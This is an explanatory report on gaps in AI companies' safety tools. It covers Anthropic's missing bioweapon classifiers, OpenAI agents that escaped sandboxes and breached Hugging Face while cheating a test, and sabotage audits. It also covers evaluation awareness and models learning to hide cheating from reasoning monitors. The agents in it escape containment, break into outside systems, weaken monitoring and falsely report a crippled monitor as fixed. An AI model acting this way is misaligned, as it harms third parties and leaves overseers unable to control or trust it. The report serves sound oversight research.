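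At the White House in September, several technology leaders signed voluntary commitments that President Trump called "morally" binding, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). A regulator might treat a broken public promise as deceptive, which would give such commitments some force but also make companies more careful about what they sign. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring every large developer to report the same error rates and incidents, and by punishing concealment more heavily than an honest report of a tool that failed. A company could then no longer lower its legal risk by publishing less than its competitors.

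Employees are another source of information when companies say little, but many are reluctant to speak openly. In 2024 OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former staff who criticised it, though Altman said it had never done so and would change the terms. Of the 1,134 employees of leading AI companies who had signed the public statement "Pacing the Frontier" by July 28, 2026, 267 did so anonymously, according to a copy of the list that akrolsmir (2026) posted. Whistleblowing policies vary widely. xAI's safety framework promises to let staff report violations anonymously and to protect them from retaliation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rated this promise fairly highly but found it short on detail. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reported that some companies had published whistleblowing policies, while one AI company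 sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over a campaign about whistleblower protections.

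## Whether an adopted tool runs where it is needed

A company can overcome all these obstacles, deploy a well-tested safeguard, and still leave some uses of its models unprotected. A test measures how a tool performs on the cases it receives, so the result doesn't cover traffic that never reaches the tool. Anthropic and OpenAI both found such gaps in 2026. Anthropic's was accidental and lasted eleven months. OpenAI had chosen which uses to monitor, and its agents broke into another company's systems during a use it had left unmonitored.

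### Anthropic's contractors

In May 2025 Anthropic released its first model with classifiers that block help with biological weapons, but until April 2026 those classifiers did not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors give feedback on its models' answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced some 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which describes Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report.

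Most of these people, whom outside vendors had vetted, could hold open-ended conversations with the models. Anthropic concluded that many vendors' checks could not have stopped even the less capable attackers it plans for, such as individuals with few resources. It thought such a person could probably have got a job as a red-teamer at a vendor before April 2026, which would have given them a reason to ask the models for dangerous things.

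The cause was a flag meant only for internal use. It turned off both the classifiers' blocking and their logging, so nothing reached the people and systems that review suspicious traffic. If the flag had turned off only the blocking, records of dangerous requests would have accumulated, and someone would probably have asked why the model was answering them. Without the logs, the platforms appeared to receive no dangerous requests.

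The absence of refusals was itself suspicious. The platforms handled about 400,000 exchanges a day. Anthropic's newest classifiers refuse about 0.05% of ordinary traffic, mostly by mistake, so if contractors' requests were like other people's, there should have been about 200 refusals a day. Counting the refusals on each platform would have shown that there were none.

After learning of the gap, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people had sent during it for harmful biological content. The model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Anthropic's own teams, who used the same infrastructure, had produced 757 of them, and another 378 came from red-teaming exercises. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations whose content could be used for both good and dangerous purposes, but no clearly concerning misuse.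 Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased real-world risk, partly because most of the conversations were short.

This is fairly good evidence that nobody used the platforms openly for weapons work. It is weaker evidence about the attacker Anthropic described, who takes a job as a red-teamer. That person's requests would probably be among the 378 red-teaming transcripts, and staff read only 8% of those. Sonnet 5 will also have missed some harmful messages, especially from senders who disguised their purpose.

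### The corrected risk rating

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February while the gap was still open, rated the risk that its models would help someone make a known type of chemical or biological weapon as "very low but not negligible". The rating relied partly on the classifiers. The report also listed manual vetting of users exempt from the classifiers as a protection, but thousands of contractors Anthropic had never vetted were exempt by accident. Anthropic had set out to assess its activities as a whole, including models it used only internally, but had not thought of the feedback platforms as a source of risk.

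In August Anthropic changed the February rating to "low". The old rating had assumed protection that was partly missing, and discovering this made Anthropic think it probably had similar problems it did not know about. It had not found an attack. rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) called the change a quiet retroactive downgrade. The change was separate from the increase in Anthropic's rating for misalignment.

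Mowshowitz agreed that other possible gaps were the right thing to worry about. If someone claimed to have got past the classifiers, there would be a good chance they had found a route where the classifiers did not run, rather than a jailbreak that defeated them. Anthropic had already had another failure on the same platforms, in which a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an access key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these models included Mythos Preview without its biological classifiers. Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning about it, but it learned from an outside tip.

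### The Hugging Face incident

Before July 2026, OpenAI concentrated its monitoring on internal coding agents and its most advanced training runs, because these could combine capable models with access to tools, sensitive systems and networks. It did not run its monitors on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity evaluation in which agents exploit software flaws to retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran these tests in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers with no direct internet access. Testing an agent in a sandbox seems less risky than connecting a coding agent to the company's systems, but only if the agent cannot escape the sandbox.

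The sandboxes had been failing since May. According to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training began leaving notes for one another on an internal server for software packages when they were stuck on tasks that required files they could not reach. The notes grew into a message board, and by May 26 some agents had reached the internet through the server. An internal team saw some of this activity at the time. On June 27 a security tool raised an alert, and staff traced it to ExploitGym agents that were using the message board. The staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the evaluation.

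A week later, the agents' activity crashed the server. OpenAI rebuilt it, which also erased the message board, and resumed its cybersecurity evaluations on July 7, before the leaders in charge of the response knew how significant the agents' communication was. The next day, agents found another way onto the internet and set up a new board.

Most of the agents involved ran on an unreleased research model, and they were trying to cheat on the test. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and that these made up 93% of the tasks discussed on the message board. The agents guessed that Hugging Face might host the solutions. Between July 11 and July 13 they ran code on 41 of its servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also attacked OpenAI's own research systems and gained administrator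 access to part of them. OpenAI detected suspicious activity on July 19 and connected it to the Hugging Face breach the next day.

Many of the agents had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. They continued because they wrongly believed the grader would also check how they had found it. A few refused to take part, and some wrote in their reasoning that the activity was probably unauthorised, so a monitor reading that reasoning would have found plenty to flag.

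Like Anthropic in its own cyber tests, OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the most its models could do. Such tests can still include a monitor that only alerts staff, because the model can continue its task while the monitor runs. OpenAI also left out the instructions and control software that its products normally use. When it later added ChatGPT's instructions and control software to the evaluation, the models' tendency to attack the surrounding infrastructure fell, in the largest case by a factor of more than 100.

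Missing coverage was only part of the failure. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) emphasised the warnings that OpenAI missed or did not act on. A tool that was running in the right place raised the June alert two weeks before the breach, but the evaluation continued.

### What OpenAI monitors now

In August OpenAI began requiring monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations that involve tools, for models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. For Astra, which might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the requirement covers every use with tools. When OpenAI released Astra, it also extended monitoring to customers' use of the model with tools.

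OpenAI says monitoring adds roughly 20% to the inference computing (the computing needed to run a model) for the uses it monitors. The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* noted that OpenAI did not say what share of its total computing it now monitors. If the monitored uses made up 30% of the total, monitoring would add 6% to it. Monitoring more uses takes more computing, which gives a company a reason to leave out uses that look safe.

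OpenAI also set two time limits. It aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its monitoring detecting concerning activity. If the activity appears to have crossed a critical security boundary, OpenAI pages its safety, security and research teams, who then have 30 minutes to show that the alert is false. If they can't, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. In June, by contrast, staff let the evaluation continue without ruling out a serious problem. Even if OpenAI meets both limits, an agent can have an hour to act after its behaviour is detected, and any delay in detection adds to that time.

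These limits mean little when nobody is on call. In August OpenAI described round-the-clock pages for the most severe alerts. By late October it acknowledged that false alarms prevented it from paging people at all hours about every use, as Diario TI (2026) reported. Its coverage then looked roughly like this:

| Use | Share monitored | Response to a serious alert |
|---|---|---|
| Most advanced reinforcement learning | All | Pages staff at any hour |
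| Evaluations with tools, for models at least as capable as Astra | All | Pages staff in working hours |
| Internal coding agents | All | Paging switched off |
| Other uses of models above GPT-5.5 Thinking | Most | Pages staff in working hours |
| Customers' use of Astra with tools | Part | Can pause the conversation; OpenAI staff do not routinely review it |

The last row is only partly covered because the monitoring applies to one of the two main ways developers can send requests to OpenAI's models. Agreements not to retain some customers' data can also limit how much context the monitor receives.

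OpenAI is trying to depend less on people responding to alerts. Some critical alerts can already pause an activity automatically, and the company is working on a system that would do so whenever nobody dismisses a critical alert within 30 minutes. In November it introduced Control Room, a way to track and stop AI workloads, according to OpenAI's news page *Safety*.

A tool's coverage can also shrink after a company sets the tool up. Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s coding agents talked themselves out of being monitored* (2026) reports that OpenAI's agents weakened some of the company's monitoring while doing ordinary engineering work.

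### A replay and a real escape

OpenAI tested the expanded system by replaying the agents' recorded behaviour from July. In the replay, the system alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the agents first left their sandbox and more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face (NDTV Profit, 2026). OpenAI believes such an alert would have given staff enough time to intervene.

The replay shows that the new system can recognise this incident, but OpenAI had used hindsight during its investigation to make its monitor better at catching the kinds of behaviour involved. It has not published an independent check of the replay, and a result from one incident can't show how often the system would miss others. The recorded agents also wrote freely about what they were doing, and a model that reveals less in its reasoning would be harder to catch.

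A replay also can't show how people would have responded. Staff received a real alert in June and let the evaluation continue. The new rules should make that less likely, but the alert still has to reach someone. The agents broke into Hugging Face on a Saturday, so an alert more than 30 hours earlier would probably have reached staff on Friday, even with paging limited to working hours. If the agents had escaped a day later, staff might not have seen the same alert until Monday. The result of a replay also applies only if the monitor is switched on, which it was not in July.

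Better evidence comes from the real escape in September, when a research model that was training offline reached a public chatbot. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that the monitors flagged the breach within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, while the training run was still going.

This time the system had to recognise an escape as it happened, and someone acted on the alert. But the model had already reached the chatbot, so the monitoring did not prevent the escape. The escape happened during the most advanced training, which is the only use for which OpenAI pages people at any hour, so an equally fast alert about an internal coding agent would not have paged anyone.

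### How gaps reduce protection

Suppose a tool catches 95% of the harmful cases it sees but runs on only 80% of the relevant use. If harmful cases are spread evenly, it catches

0.80 × 0.95 = 0.76,

or 76% of them. Of every 100 harmful cases, 20 never reach the tool and 4 reach it but get through. The company would therefore gain little from a better tool. Raising the catch rate from 95% to 99% would bring the total to about 79%, while extending the existing tool from 80% to 90% of use would bring it to 85.5%.

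The result is worse if harm is concentrated where the tool does not run. If harmful cases are four times as common in the uncovered fifth of use as in the rest, half of all harmful cases occur there, and the tool catches only 47.5% of the total. Attackers who learn about a gap will tend to concentrate harm there. Harm can also be rarer in the gap than elsewhere. Most of Anthropic's contractors were presumably doing their jobs, so the gap may have let through fewer harmful cases than its size suggests.

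When a monitor only sends alerts, protection also depends on how staff respond. If they act in time on three quarters of the alerts in the even case, they stop 57% of the harmful cases (0.76 × 0.75). OpenAI could therefore improve its protection by putting more people on call or reducing false alarms, even if its monitors caught no more harmful cases.

### An inventory of coverage

To do this calculation for its own tools, a company needs a list of every way people or software can use each model, including public products, developer access, contractors' platforms, staff tools, training runs, evaluations, and agents started by other agents. Each entry would record which safeguards run and whether they block, alert or only log. It would also name anyone exempt from them, who approved the exemption and when it ends.

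The company should measure the share of traffic that each tool actually checks, because a tool may be misconfigured. Outside reviewers found that some of the coding traffic OpenAI meant to monitor may have gone unreviewed. A simple test is to send each route, at regular intervals, a request that should trigger the safeguard. On Anthropic's feedback platforms, one such request would have revealed on the first day that the classifiers were missing.

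No leading developer appears to publish a complete inventory. Anthropic's February report came close in one respect, as it listed all the company's Claude models and included an appendix on their protection levels. But a list organised by model can show that a model has the stronger protections without showing that they are off on one platform. Anthropic's account of its review of 141,006 evaluation runs was also incomplete. Rep. Casar's office complained in a letter to the company that it had not fully explained which period, models and types of evaluation the review covered. The count is also hard to interpret without knowing how many runs Anthropic did not review.

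Anthropic said it disclosed its classifier gap partly so that other developers would check for the same problem. The Next Web noted at the time that no rival had published anything comparable. OpenAI published its own account of missing coverage within two weeks, and has since described its coverage by type of use in some detail. No other company has come as close to publishing an inventory of its monitoring. For some uses, however, OpenAI describes its coverage only as "most", which could mean 55% or 99%.

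A company can reasonably keep parts of an inventory private, since a list of unguarded routes would help attackers. It could publish the share of each type of use it covers and give outside auditors the full list. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps oversee the company, can already request an outside review of the Risk Reports, but had not done so for the August report.

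An inventory also depends on someone remembering every use, and Anthropic had overlooked an entire set of platforms. It is safer to stop a model from running unless the required safeguard is on or someone has approved an exception. OpenAI is moving in this direction. Help Net Security reported that the company plans to require a safety case for the monitoring of every category of workload and to automatically shut down any workload that falls short. Under that rule, a forgotten evaluation would fail to start, so the people who needed it would have to ask why.

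## Whether partial tools create false reassurance

Critics often expect partial tools to produce a lot of what they call false reassurance, which is more confidence in safety than a company's tools justify. The February 2026 risk rating that Anthropic later corrected is an example. But the critics' argument combines three claims that need different evidence.

A safety tool can give a misleading result. A model may behave well in a test because it recognises the test, or a company may advertise a safety score that mostly measures general ability, a practice called safetywashing. To show that a result is misleading, researchers have to compare it with what is known to be true of the model, for instance by running the tool on models in which they have planted faults.

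People can also overestimate a tool even when its test results are accurate. If a classifier stops 76% of harmful requests, it misleads people only if they think it stops more. Researchers could test for this by asking people what a tool does and comparing their answers with its measured performance.

The most serious claim is that people take more risk because they have the tool, an effect called licensing. Showing this would require comparing similar decisions made with and without the tool. Evidence that a company overrates its classifier isn't enough, because the company can still delay a release.

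### Models that recognise tests

Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is probably being tested. Apollo Research (2026), an organisation that tests models for deception, warns that a model capable of both deceiving people and recognising tests could appear harmless until a company deploys it.

In *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in December 2026 that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, that some are weakening faster than they had anticipated. In 96% of cases in one test, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, according to the Chinese news report *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (凤凰网, 2026).

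A model that considers whether it is in a test has not necessarily concluded that it is, or changed what it does. We would also want to know how often it has the same thought during real work, because a model that suspects a test almost everywhere can't use that suspicion to behave well only in tests.

Anthropic's own measure is closer to behaviour. The company used interpretability tools to look for signs that a model internally treated a situation as a test and let this shape a substantive choice. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means the signs were connected to something the model did. Mythos 5.2 scored at least 6 in 43% of its automated audit transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, reports these figures and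 criticises Anthropic for offering little or no estimate of how much the awareness changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction.

The effect could be large in the worst case. Suppose a model misbehaves in 1% of the situations it takes to be real and never when it suspects a test. In 1,000 test runs, we would expect ten failures if it never suspected a test, about six if it suspected one in 43% of runs, and fewer than one if it suspected one in 96%. A developer who saw no failures in that last case would have learned very little.

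But a model that is aware of being tested can also look worse in tests than it is in real use. OpenAI found that models that reason more about tests and grading followed warnings more often in real work than in similar test cases.

Bad behaviour in a test is informative even if the model thought nothing was real, but a test that finds no bad behaviour deserves less trust. In July 2026, during one of AISI's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 tried to attack real people who had nothing to do with its task. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the situation in simulations for *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. The model often reasoned that its targets were simulated, but its justifications were invalid. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore advise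 testers to treat such behaviour as important evidence of misalignment, whatever the model's reasoning about simulations.

Testers can reduce the problem by making tests more realistic. AISI built a tool for placing models in convincing research environments, and when it ran real deployment tasks through the tool, models could not reliably tell the tool's versions from the original data. AISI found no sabotage of research by Claude Opus 4.1, Sonnet 4.5 or a preview of Opus 4.5. However, the models could still recognise the safety-related scenarios to some extent, and these are the ones in which a dangerous model would benefit most from behaving well. AISI also noted that a sophisticated model might not attempt sabotage until it was confident of success.

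Apollo Research wants outside testers to have access to models' internals so that they can detect when a model suspects it is being tested but doesn't write that down. Testers could also use steering, which means changing a model's internal activity during a test, for example to weaken its sense that the situation is artificial. Evaluators have already used steering on Claude Mythos Preview.

### Anthropic's test with overt saboteurs

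Anthropic uses Claude to write research code, generate training data and help assess new models, so it audits each new model for misalignment before deploying it. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman et al., 2026) tested whether these audits would detect a model that sabotaged its work without trying to hide it.

The team started with a version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 that had knowledge of Anthropic's internal systems. To make saboteurs, they instructed it to sabotage Anthropic's work and recorded what it did on realistic internal tasks. They then removed the instructions and the private reasoning from the records and trained copies of the model on the rest. One saboteur was trained on examples of blatant sabotage, and two were trained on examples in which the model had been told to be subtle. One of those two was also trained on invented documents in which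 Claude turns against Anthropic after witnessing serious safety violations. The two harmless models used for comparison were the original and a copy trained on documents about Claude's constitution.

An automated agent then put the models through staged situations, producing about 2,100 transcripts from roughly 700 starting instructions. Sam Bowman, who plays a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to decide which models were saboteurs, without knowing how the team had trained each one. He identified all five correctly, putting the chance that each saboteur was trying to sabotage Anthropic above 97% and the chance for each harmless model below 50%.

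Guessing at random would get all five right about once in 32 attempts, so the score alone is modest evidence. The transcripts are more convincing. One saboteur, asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, emptied the monitor's lists of warning signs so that it could no longer detect deception, then reported the problem fixed.

On its own, the automated agent would have exposed only the blatant saboteur. It nearly always flagged sabotage correctly in individual transcripts, but it lost the evidence when it summarised thousands of them. Even the harmless models in this experiment misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models, and this erratic behaviour hid the other two saboteurs in the averages. Bowman found them by reading the transcripts with the highest scores. A company that read only the summary would have been misled, even though the tool had already flagged the sabotage.

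The harmless models behaved worse than released ones, which made the experiment unrealistically hard. If they had behaved as well, the audit could have picked out all three saboteurs from their scores. But the saboteurs also misbehaved in some programming work unrelated to Anthropic, which made the experiment easier.

Success with overt saboteurs is much weaker evidence that auditors would catch subtle ones. The two models trained on subtler examples still sometimes did obviously destructive things, and nobody had trained any of the models to evade an audit. A careful saboteur would write code with flaws that look like honest mistakes, so no single transcript would reveal the sabotage. Auditors would have to compare how often it fails with how often an honest model fails. If an honest model makes a certain kind of mistake in 5% of tasks and a saboteur makes it in 7%, auditors would need about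 2,200 tasks from each to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. They would also need an honest model of the same ability, which they may not have. Treutlein and colleagues had not seen their automated agents investigate this kind of pattern effectively.

A saboteur that recognised the audit would be even harder to catch. In one transcript, a saboteur received an unauthorised request to deploy another model and considered whether it was a test. It reasoned that refusing might build trust and give it more freedom for later sabotage, so it refused. Anthropic would want a model to refuse such a request, so only the written reasoning revealed the motive.

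### Relying too much on a tool

Automation bias is psychologists' term for over-reliance on automated aids. Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick studied it in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999), in which students monitored instruments in a simulated flight. Students with a very reliable but imperfect automated aid missed roughly two in five of the events it failed to point out, while students without an aid missed hardly any. Many of those with the aid also followed its wrong advice when their instruments contradicted it.

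Expertise reduces the tendency to trust a tool when it is wrong, but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate mammograms and showed them ratings that supposedly came from an AI system. When the suggested rating was right, both inexperienced and very experienced radiologists were right about 80% of the time. When it was wrong, inexperienced radiologists were right about 20% of the time and very experienced ones about 45%.

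Partial coverage can also mislead people by leading them to take the absence of a warning as a sign of safety. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues put warnings on some false news headlines but not others. People who saw these warnings rated the unmarked false headlines as slightly more accurate than people who saw no warnings did. Someone using a chatbot that blocks some dangerous advice might similarly assume that any advice it does give is safe, though an experiment on headlines can't establish this.

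Conditions at AI companies seem likely to encourage over-reliance. Researchers from the University of Oxford and SaferAI applied hazard analysis to a generic AI company that they pieced together from public documents. According to Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026), they pointed out that a coding agent submits its work with its own explanation, so a reviewer may judge the code by the agent's account of its purpose. Over months, the agent's code and tests also become reviewers' standard for what looks normal. Staff may remove monitoring rules that have never caught anything, although a rule may have caught nothing because nothing has gone wrong yet. The researchers identified these hazards from companies' descriptions of their systems and did not observe how reviewers behave.

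### Taking more risk because of a tool

*The Effects of Automobile Safety Regulation* (1975), by the economist Sam Peltzman, makes the classic argument that safety measures encourage risk-taking. Engineering studies implied that American road deaths would have been 20% higher without the legally required safety devices in cars. Peltzman argued that the rules had not reduced deaths at all, largely because protected drivers drove less carefully. Some of his data suggested that the rules had saved people inside cars but caused more pedestrian deaths.

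Later research has mostly found a smaller effect. *The Effects of Mandatory Seat Belt Laws on Driving Behavior and Traffic Fatalities* (Alma Cohen and Liran Einav, 2003) used data on belt use across the United States and found that wearing belts reduced deaths overall, though by less than the government had estimated. It found no significant evidence that wearing belts made people drive carelessly. Russell Sobel and Todd Nesbit (2007) did find that NASCAR drivers drove more recklessly as their cars became safer, but not by enough to cancel the benefit.

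An AI company may be more like a racing driver than an ordinary motorist, because it knows exactly which protections it has and gains a lot by going faster. But it would have to take much more risk to cancel out the benefit of a good tool. If a classifier stops a share *c* of harm and the company responds by multiplying its exposure by *k*, for instance by serving more people, harm is multiplied by *k*(1 − *c*). A classifier that stops 76% of harm would therefore increase total harm only if exposure grew more than fourfold.

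Increasing exposure because a safety tool is in place is more dangerous when a company overestimates the tool. A company that thinks its classifier stops 95% of harm might accept twenty times the exposure and expect no more harm than before it had the classifier. If the classifier actually stops 76%, harm would rise to 4.8 times that original level.

None of these experiments and traffic studies examined decisions at AI companies. They make it plausible that some people there rely too much on partial tools, but they also give reason to doubt that extra risk-taking usually cancels the whole benefit. Testing this directly would require records of what companies planned to release before a safeguard was ready, what they released afterwards, and which other protections they removed.

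### Caveats and planted failures

Companies can reduce false reassurance by stating what a tool does not cover. AISI did this when it used a monitor to look for models cheating in its tests. It estimated how much the monitor missed by checking it against cheating that staff had identified by hand, and presented the results as a lower bound on the number of attempts. OpenAI uses AI agents to search for bad behaviour in other models. It acknowledges that these adversarial audits depend on the auditors' methods and resources, and do not show how common a problem is in real use.

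Caveats about a tool's limits help only people who take them into account. Many universities adopted detectors of AI-written text despite OpenAI's warnings about its own detector. Caveats would probably have more effect if they changed decisions, for example by requiring a second safeguard wherever the first is untested.

A company can also plant failures and see whether its tools and staff find them. Airport security services do this by inserting images of fake weapons into X-ray scans of real bags, which measures screeners' performance and keeps them alert. An AI company could use planted failures to check whether a monitoring rule that has raised no alerts still works.

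Anthropic has planted failures in models since at least March 2025, when it announced an exercise described in its *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025). Anthropic trained a model to pursue a hidden objective, and teams investigated the model without knowing what the objective was.

The number of planted failures limits what a company can conclude. If a tool catches all 30 planted failures, its miss rate on failures of that kind could still be almost 10%. The company would need about 300 catches in a row to be 95% confident that the rate was below 1%. Staff can plant only the failures they can imagine, and a model trained to misbehave may leave clues that a naturally misaligned one would not. In Anthropic's test, some of the sabotaging models' confessions may have been side effects of their training, though the audit also found plenty of sabotage in their actions.

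### Outside reviews of risk reports

Outside reviewers can check whether a company trusts its safeguards too much, and Anthropic has let METR examine some of its reasoning. In October 2025, Anthropic published a trial assessment of the risk from misaligned models, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025), alongside METR's review of it. When METR (2026) later reviewed the sabotage report on Claude Opus 4.6, Anthropic shared five passages it had removed from the public version and a draft of its internal review, and answered more than two dozen questions.

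METR's most critical review concerned another part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, where Anthropic concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6, or a less capable model, automating research and development was very low. METR thought the evidence did not adequately support this. Anthropic had cited a survey about the use of its models, but METR objected to the small sample, the coarse questions and how Anthropic had framed them. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a negative one. METR added that AI could substantially speed up AI research, and so contribute to the danger, before fully automating it.

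METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had seen only Anthropic's evidence. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after Opus 4.6 was released, including its own tests of the model. Anthropic was therefore more confident than its published evidence justified, even though METR thought the conclusion was right. A reader who checked only whether the two organisations agreed would have missed this.

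### Embedded evaluators

In September 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the companies with access similar to an employee's. They also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that a company cannot publish everything relevant to its safety, because some of it would help attackers or competitors. Evaluators can examine the unpublished information and publish their conclusions.

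Anthropic's first choice was the consulting firm Accenture, and each company expected to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay Accenture directly, although it thinks the money should eventually come from pooled or government funds. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter on what independence requires, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. They wrote that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make payment depend on the findings. Accenture appears not to meet the condition on other business, since it already ran a joint business group with Anthropic, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

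Some people also doubt that METR is independent enough. David Sacks, who used to advise the White House on AI, and other critics point to its connections with people who work for Anthropic or have invested in it. METR replies that neither AI companies nor their executives give it money. That answers the concern about payment but not the one about personal ties, which are hard to avoid in a field with few experts.

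By mid-October, six METR employees had Anthropic hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as the company's own risk assessment teams. They could not access customer data, legally privileged material or the design of the models. Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions, which METR can publicly question without revealing the redacted content. Other evaluators have weaker rights. SecureBio, a nonprofit reviewing Anthropic's assessment of chemical and biological risks, needs the company's approval to publish, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*.

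METR used these rights in November, when its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* disclosed that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk freely and describe in general terms what was missing. Outsiders could not check how METR had weighed the evidence, which had several plausible interpretations, but they knew how much they were taking on trust.

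OpenAI had allowed less disclosure in a pilot that summer. One researcher each from METR and Redwood Research found several weaknesses in the company's internal monitoring system. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary that the company had the right to redact, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The evaluators could not independently disclose any redactions. OpenAI told them it had patched all the vulnerabilities affecting its production safeguards, but they had not verified this. The review is good evidence that outsiders can find faults the company missed, but much weaker evidence that the repaired system works.

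OpenAI announced a larger programme in November, in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. METR will examine alignment and monitoring in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, and Transluce will look for gaps in its alignment tests. Goodfire will analyse models during training, mainly for OpenAI's researchers, but will also publish its findings, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Apollo Research will place six people inside OpenAI for four months to look for models that try to subvert their training or oversight.

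Critics said this fell short of the employee-like access that Sam Altman had promised. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees, and that none could read the company's internal messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team has to involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance, which could discourage the people most likely to know about an overlooked problem from coming forward. OpenAI replied that evaluators can ask to speak to more employees, that this kind of work has no standards yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the choice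 of evaluators but agreed that the programme did not meet Altman's pledge.

Narrow access is less of a problem if evaluators can say how narrow it was. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work an essential part of the agreement. If evaluators lacked that right, a company could cite their review of one training run as if they had approved everything the company does.

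## Whether using a tool now harms later safety

A partial tool could work well, run on every model and mislead nobody, yet still leave a company worse off a few years later. Using the tool might make it less effective, as many researchers fear will happen with chain-of-thought monitoring. The tool might also divert people and money from a fuller solution. Interpretability is a good field in which to look for this diversion, because the teams at Google DeepMind and Anthropic have both shifted from trying to explain models completely to work they can use soon.

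### Why written reasoning is informative

A language model does a fixed amount of computing for each token it writes. If a problem takes more consecutive steps than that allows, the model has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person multiplies large numbers on paper. The text is then part of the computation, so a model planning something complicated and harmful would probably have to write down some of the plan. Models also learned how to reason from human writing, and they tend to think in ordinary words even when they don't need to.

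Neither fact guarantees anything. A model can delete a log without much thought, and so without writing about it first.

In *Loss of Oversight* (2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues interviewed 25 experts for the UK AI Security Institute. They divide oversight into auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation, and investigating incidents afterwards. Written reasoning helps with all three. The agents that broke into Hugging Face, for instance, left written evidence that some of them thought the activity was unauthorised. A company whose models stopped reasoning openly would therefore lose evidence useful for audits and investigations as well as for monitoring.

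### Rewarding reasoning that looks good

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, 2025) reports what happened when OpenAI trained a model to keep bad intentions out of its reasoning. OpenAI used a weaker model, GPT-4o, to monitor a reasoning model as it learned to program. The reasoning model sometimes cheated on its tasks and often wrote that it was about to. The monitor caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the reasoning and 60% when it saw only the actions. OpenAI then cut the model's reward whenever the monitor found cheating in its reasoning. This stopped some of the cheating, but after enough training the model went on cheating without writing about it, and the monitor usually missed it.

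If a developer penalises a model when its reasoning reveals cheating, training can teach the model to hide the cheating, which makes the monitor useless. Suppose a model earns one point for passing a test and loses one if its reasoning reveals that it cheated. It can solve the task honestly 30% of the time, and cheating always works. Honest work then earns 0.3 points on average, open cheating earns nothing, and cheating without mentioning it earns a full point. Reinforcement learning makes a model more likely to repeat whatever scored well, so once the model happens to cheat silently, training will favour that over the other two approaches.

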